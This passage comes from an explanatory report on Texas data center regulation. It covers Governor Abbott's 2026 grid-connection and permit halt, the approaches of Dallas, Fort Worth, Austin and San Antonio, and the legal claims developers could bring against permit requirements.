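Closing an $836 million data center this way could cost Dallas hundreds of millions of dollars, so it makes sense to let existing centers continue operating. The right to expand them is less clear, because the law protects someone who keeps using a property "in the same manner", and a city could argue that adding a second building, or replacing office servers with much hotter AI chips, is a different use.

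### Governor Abbott's order

On August 3, 2026, while Dallas was considering its rules, Governor Greg Abbott halted many data centers by telling the Public Utility Commission of Texas and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more. ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects at the time, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). About 90% of the new power requests were for data centers.

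The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what developers must disclose: their tax breaks and other public aid, power and water use, cooling technology, owners, and plans to protect neighbors from noise, light and traffic. The utility commission and ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that doesn't comply.

The legal basis for the order is weak. Abbott issued it in a letter and said it was necessary because some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. The state budget act required the survey, but that doesn't obviously give a governor power to stop grid connections. Abbott appoints the utility commissioners, however, and they approved ERCOT's delays on August 20, so a developer challenging the halt would have to contest both the letter and the commission's decision. The order had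 no end date, and Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) points out that it didn't make clear whether a project could proceed once its own audit was complete.

On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. This affected even developers who plan to avoid the grid with gas generators, because they still need an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two advocacy groups soon found 35 permitting actions that regulators had taken in the weeks after the order. The agency said it suspended the permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

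The environmental halt ended in mid-November, after Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. ERCOT had received responses from 93% of 465 projects, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT planned to report its findings on December 10 and discuss them with the utility commission on December 17. The halt on grid connections appears to have remained in place in early December.

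State policy could soon get stricter. Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had pledged to impose an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the Legislature passes protections for Texans, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026). She takes office in January 2027. Like Abbott, she would have to work mostly through state agencies, because a governor can't rewrite a city's zoning code on her own.

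The state's halt gives Dallas only a little more time, because a developer waiting for power can still file plans with the city and lock in the old zoning. Crow's first building might not be in the queue for large projects. Texas's rules for large power users generally start at 75 MW at a single site, and the building is planned at 70 MW, though the full campus would be far over the threshold.

### What other Texas cities have done

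Fort Worth has worked on its rules longer than Dallas and has had more trouble with them. *Data Center Development Regulations* (McEachern, 2026), presented to the council at a June 2 work session, outlined a package covering zoning, noise, water, wastewater and tax incentives. The zoning commission voted 7-4 on July 8 to recommend against the proposed ordinance, according to *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules* (Lopez, 2026). At least one protester at the meeting wanted a moratorium instead.

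On August 11, the Fort Worth council unanimously took the first steps toward a moratorium. If the council approves it, the moratorium would begin in February 2027 and last 90 days, the initial limit for one based on inadequate rules (Lopez, 2026, *Data center moratorium takes first steps*). It was still only a possibility on November 10, when the council received new recommendations (Castillo and Freemon, 2026, *Fort Worth leaders receive data center recommendations that could lead to moratorium*).

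The delay gives Fort Worth time to prepare the findings and schedule that state law requires. It also gives developers about six months' warning, and chapter 245 will protect those who file before the pause starts, so the pause may stop very few of the projects that prompted it.

Austin is trying to go further. In late August, its council began the process of banning large data centers (Bingamon, 2026, *Council Begins Process of Banning Large-Scale Data Centers*). If Austin does this through its land development code, the limits on moratoriums won't apply, because the ban would be permanent.

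San Antonio has required council approval for every data center since October 29. Lewisville, a suburb north of Dallas, requires special use permits.

| City | Approach | Stage | Could the council refuse a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | A new land use with standards for noise, cooling and buffers | Preliminary staff recommendations | Not if standards are all it adopts |
| Fort Worth | A 90-day moratorium from February 2027, with new rules | Under consideration in November | It could delay new projects during the pause |
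| Austin | A ban on large data centers | Process began in August | The code would rule out large ones |
| San Antonio | Council approval for every project | In force since October 29 | Yes |
| Lewisville | Special use permits | Adopted | Yes |

Denton, Austin and San Antonio own their electric utilities, so they also have some influence over the terms on which a data center gets power. A city utility can ask a large customer to pay for new equipment or cut its use during shortages, though it can't refuse service just because residents dislike the customer. Dallas and Fort Worth rely mainly on Oncor, a state-regulated private company, so they have to depend more on zoning.

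These cities can zone only within their city limits. *Data Centers* (2026), a presentation to the city council of Angleton, south of Houston, warns that landowners can also remove their property from the area just outside a city where the city has some control over subdivisions. If Dallas makes building in the city much harder, some developers may move to land where neither a city nor a county can zone, and the noise would then affect people there instead of Dallas residents.

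### The claims a permit requirement avoids

Requiring a special use permit would protect a Texas city from several of the claims that developers have brought elsewhere. The ultra vires claim, which was strong against Hill County, is weak against a city because state law expressly lets cities zone. The limits on moratoriums shouldn't apply either, as long as the city processes applications. If it accepted them and did nothing for a year, a developer could reasonably call that an illegal moratorium.

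Due process claims also become harder to win, because a new applicant who needs a council vote usually has no protected property interest in the permit. The applicant gets notice and a hearing, so it has weaker grounds for a procedural claim.

A takings claim against these zoning rules would be weaker than one against a ban, since the owner might still get a permit and can use the land for other things in the meantime. Texas courts also tend not to favor owners after a rezoning. In *Sheffield Development Co. v. City of Glenn Heights* (2004), a Dallas suburb reduced the number of homes allowed on a developer's land soon after the developer bought it. A jury found that this cut the land's value by 38%, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the rezoning was not a taking.

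The main gap is that many projects that have already filed have existing rights, so a new permit requirement won't bind them. Developers will therefore keep suing over what they filed and when. DC Blox's dispute with Nashville over its warehouse floor plans shows how confusing these disputes can get. Dallas could reduce the confusion by keeping clear records of each application and stating in the ordinance how it treats pending ones.

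### The claims that remain

A permit system also gives developers more decisions to challenge, because the council has to defend every refusal instead of a single ban. If San Antonio approved one 200 MW project and refused a similar one a mile away, the second developer could claim that the refusal was arbitrary or that the city had singled it out. It would find a comparable project more easily than ExoticRidge did with its bitcoin mine in Tennessee.

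The developer would probably still lose if the city had a plausible reason. In *Mayhew v. Town of Sunnyvale* (1998), landowners wanted to build more than 3,600 homes on about 1,200 acres in a suburb east of Dallas. The town refused to approve the plan, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected the owners' takings, due process and equal protection claims. A city that refused a data center next to an apartment building because of noise would be in a similarly strong position, especially if it had the developer's own noise study.

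Written criteria would help with the harder cases. If the ordinance tells the council to consider noise, water, power supply and distance from homes, a refusal that discusses those points looks reasoned. If the ordinance only tells the council to decide what is best for the city, a developer can more easily suggest that members were reacting to a crowd or favoring a competitor. But detailed criteria also give a developer that meets all of them a better claim to approval.

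Permit conditions can also create legal problems. Councils often approve a project only if the developer pays for roads, pipes or parks, and the US Constitution requires such demands to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Flower Mound, next to Lewisville, required a developer to pay to rebuild a road beside its subdivision. In *Town of Flower Mound v. Stafford Estates* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court held that this was a taking because the town had not shown that the cost was proportional to the traffic the homes would add. The town had to pay about $425,000.

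A Texas city could therefore require a developer to pay for the water main its data center needs, but would have a weaker legal case for making approval depend on a donation to an unrelated park. Such demands are tempting when a data center is worth billions of dollars, and the developer may agree to them to save time. A developer that refuses and loses its permit could still sue, because the US Supreme Court held in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that the limits on these demands also apply when the government denies the permit.
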